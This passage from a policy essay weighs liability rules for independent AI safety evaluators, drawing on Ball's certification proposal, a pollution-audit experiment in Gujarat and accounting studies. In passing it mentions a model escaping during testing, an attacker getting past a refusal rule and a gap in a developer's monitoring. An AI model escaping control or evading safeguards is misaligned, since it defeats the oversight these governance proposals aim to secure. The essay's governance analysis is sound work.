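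The requirement to follow best practices would also lead to the same argument as an ordinary negligence case. After an attack, the patients would say that a careful evaluator would have retested the final version, and the evaluator would say that nobody required it to. The safe harbor would save an evaluator from a long trial only if someone had already written down, fairly precisely, what the evaluator had to do.

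*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect the developer instead. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them every year. Developers that chose to join and earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for their own use of their models, including a test in which one escaped.

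Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a criminal's call, and he thinks a developer can't sensibly pay for everything people might do with AI. He also distrusts the tort system as a way of setting standards, because juries have no special expertise, lawyers pursue whoever has the most money, and only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims. He contrasts this with the federal vaccine injury program, where by one estimate 85% reaches them.

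The comparison with the vaccine program also shows a weakness in Ball's plan. The program pays people who give up lawsuits, but the plan has no compensation fund. Unless the hospital patients could prove something worse than negligence, they would have no claim against a certified developer and would get nothing in exchange. They would then have a strong reason to sue the certifier, because the safe harbor covers only developers. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because phone companies don't hire experts to find out which callers their system will help to commit fraud.

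Ball suggests two milder alternatives. The immunity might cover only harm below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, and would then still cover the hospital attack. Or a presumption of reasonable care could replace the immunity, as in one draft of California's SB 813.

He would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. Revocation would end the immunity of all the certifier's clients at once, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid a lax one. But if four of the six largest developers used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose all four to lawsuits because the certifier made a mistake about one of them. The commission could more easily fine the certifier.

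Brundage, Ball and their colleagues write in a footnote that the case for protecting developers from liability is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model and even best practices could not plausibly have stopped them. They warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits. On that view, the hospital developer should be protected if the attacker used an entirely new trick, but not if the old refusal rule would have stopped him.

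### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors tell the truth comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. A private auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, takes pollution readings and recommends improvements. The rules looked strict. An audit team could examine at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the state could decertify dishonest auditors.

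But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants that disclosed a payment paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of most plants would have cost more than that, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region, they randomly put half the plants under new rules:

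- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones

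Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing better auditors.

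The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment did not test liability, because nobody gained a new right to sue. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have some evidence from outside the randomized comparison that linking pay to accuracy helped. This gives some support to Cunningham's earlier argument, in *Beyond Liability* (2007), for rewarding effective gatekeepers.

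For AI, the repeated readings may be the most useful part. A second team could run the hospital evaluator's prompts on the same version of the model and see whether they count the same number of failures. This would quickly expose invented tests or generous grading. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which an oversight body has another auditor redo an audit with the same access.

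But a repeat test can't find a danger that neither team thought of. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions on any working day, whereas a model might help with one disastrous attack after months of harmless use. Suppose one release in 500 leads to such an attack and the leading developers together make 50 releases a year. There would be one attack every ten years on average, far too few to show which evaluators are good.

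Overseers could collect more data on evaluators' performance by planting flaws for them to find. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are simulated. For example, an overseer might secretly put ten known weaknesses into test versions of a filter over a year. If one evaluator found nine and another found four, the overseer would have some evidence of which was better at finding weaknesses, without waiting for a disaster.

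Gujarat's regulator could also punish the plants, but an honest AI evaluation will not make a model safer if the developer can ignore it and nobody else acts.

### Auditors under stricter and looser liability

Accounting research offers more direct evidence about lawsuits, although none of it is as clean as a randomized experiment. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compares audits of the same American companies before and after they first sold shares to the public. Section 11 covers the accounts used in the sale, while later accounts come under a law that is easier on auditors. The accounts were more conservative under the stricter law, and the auditors charged more. But the company and its directors can also be sued under section 11, so their own caution may partly explain the more conservative accounts.

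State law also varies, as with the three tests for careless statements. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive if the client's state exposed auditors to more liability.

The same pattern appeared after Congress made securities suits harder to win in 1995 and limited many careless defendants' liability to their own share of the loss. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* that, after the law changed, auditors of companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have warned investors beforehand.

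However, Lennox and Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, found no evidence that audit quality fell at the many British firms that switched to a legal form protecting partners' personal assets if the firm loses a lawsuit. One possible reason is that *Caparo* had already made it hard for British investors to sue auditors, so the partners had less to fear. The firm's own money and reputation also remained at risk.

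These studies suggest that auditors respond to liability, mainly by becoming more cautious and charging more. But more caution doesn't always make an audit better. An auditor that warns about every struggling company will never miss a bankruptcy, but its warnings will be useless. An AI evaluator under similar pressure could write that it "cannot rule out" serious harm from any model, which wouldn't help readers tell which models are dangerous.

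Researchers can check financial auditors' warnings against thousands of companies that did or did not fail. AI evaluation has no comparable record, and the link from a bad evaluation to an injury is much harder to trace. An evaluator might do poor work for its whole career without being sued, then be ruined by one unlucky case. Small, quick penalties are likely to work better than lawsuits for maintaining the quality of everyday work. For example, Kalkar and colleagues propose making an evaluator redo or extend its tests at its own expense when a reviewer finds that the evidence doesn't support its conclusion. Lawsuits would still be needed to deal with reckless evaluators and compensate injured people.

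### Evaluators that also advise

Kalkar and colleagues would bar independent verification organizations from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They would also have a separate administrator collect fees from developers, then choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in how the administrator was run. The second proposal has better evidence behind it. In an experiment in Gujarat, auditors gave advice to the plants they audited under both the old system and the new one, and their reports became much more honest when the way they were chosen, paid and checked changed. This suggests that an evaluator can recommend improvements and still report honestly. It doesn't show that advice is harmless, because the experiment did not compare auditors who gave advice with auditors who didn't, and the recommendations were part of the audit, not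 an expensive extra.

A complete ban on advice would also waste scarce knowledge. It would perversely stop METR's David Rein from explaining how to close the gap he found in Anthropic's monitoring. Even California's law requires auditors to describe repairs where appropriate, though it bars them from auditing systems they materially designed.

Requiring evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest burdens them less than making them liable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. An investor who reads that an evaluator designed a developer's filter can discount the evaluator's praise of it. Patients at a hospital that uses the developer's system never see the report, so disclosure helps them only if it leads the developer or someone else to ask for a second opinion.

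The remaining option is to let evaluators advise but hold them to stricter liability when they judge their own designs. If an evaluator specified or wrote a safeguard and then publicly vouched for it, a legislature could shift the burden of proof on carelessness to the evaluator. The evaluator would have to show that it had tested the safeguard as thoroughly as a careful outsider would have. It could avoid this burden by having an independent evaluator do the final test. The rule should not apply to an evaluator that only describes a flaw and suggests a remedy, because evaluators would then start withholding useful suggestions.

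Coffee's cap could help keep the total manageable, but the law would have to specify which fees count. Partnoy raised this question about auditors, citing a study in which American companies paid them an average of $1.3 million for audits and $3.2 million for consulting. Suppose the hospital evaluator charged $150,000 for testing and $300,000 for design advice. If only the testing fee counted, a cap of ten times that fee would be $1.5 million, and the evaluator would have a reason to bill as much work as possible as advice. If both fees counted, the cap would be $4.5 million, and the evaluator's maximum liability would grow with its advisory work.

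The evidence so far suggests that this combination is better than either a ban or disclosure alone. It lets experts fix the problems they find and gives them a reason to let someone else check the result. The developer would still have to pay at least $35.5 million of the losses from the hospital attack, so a law that capped the evaluator's share should also require the developer to carry enough insurance to cover the rest.
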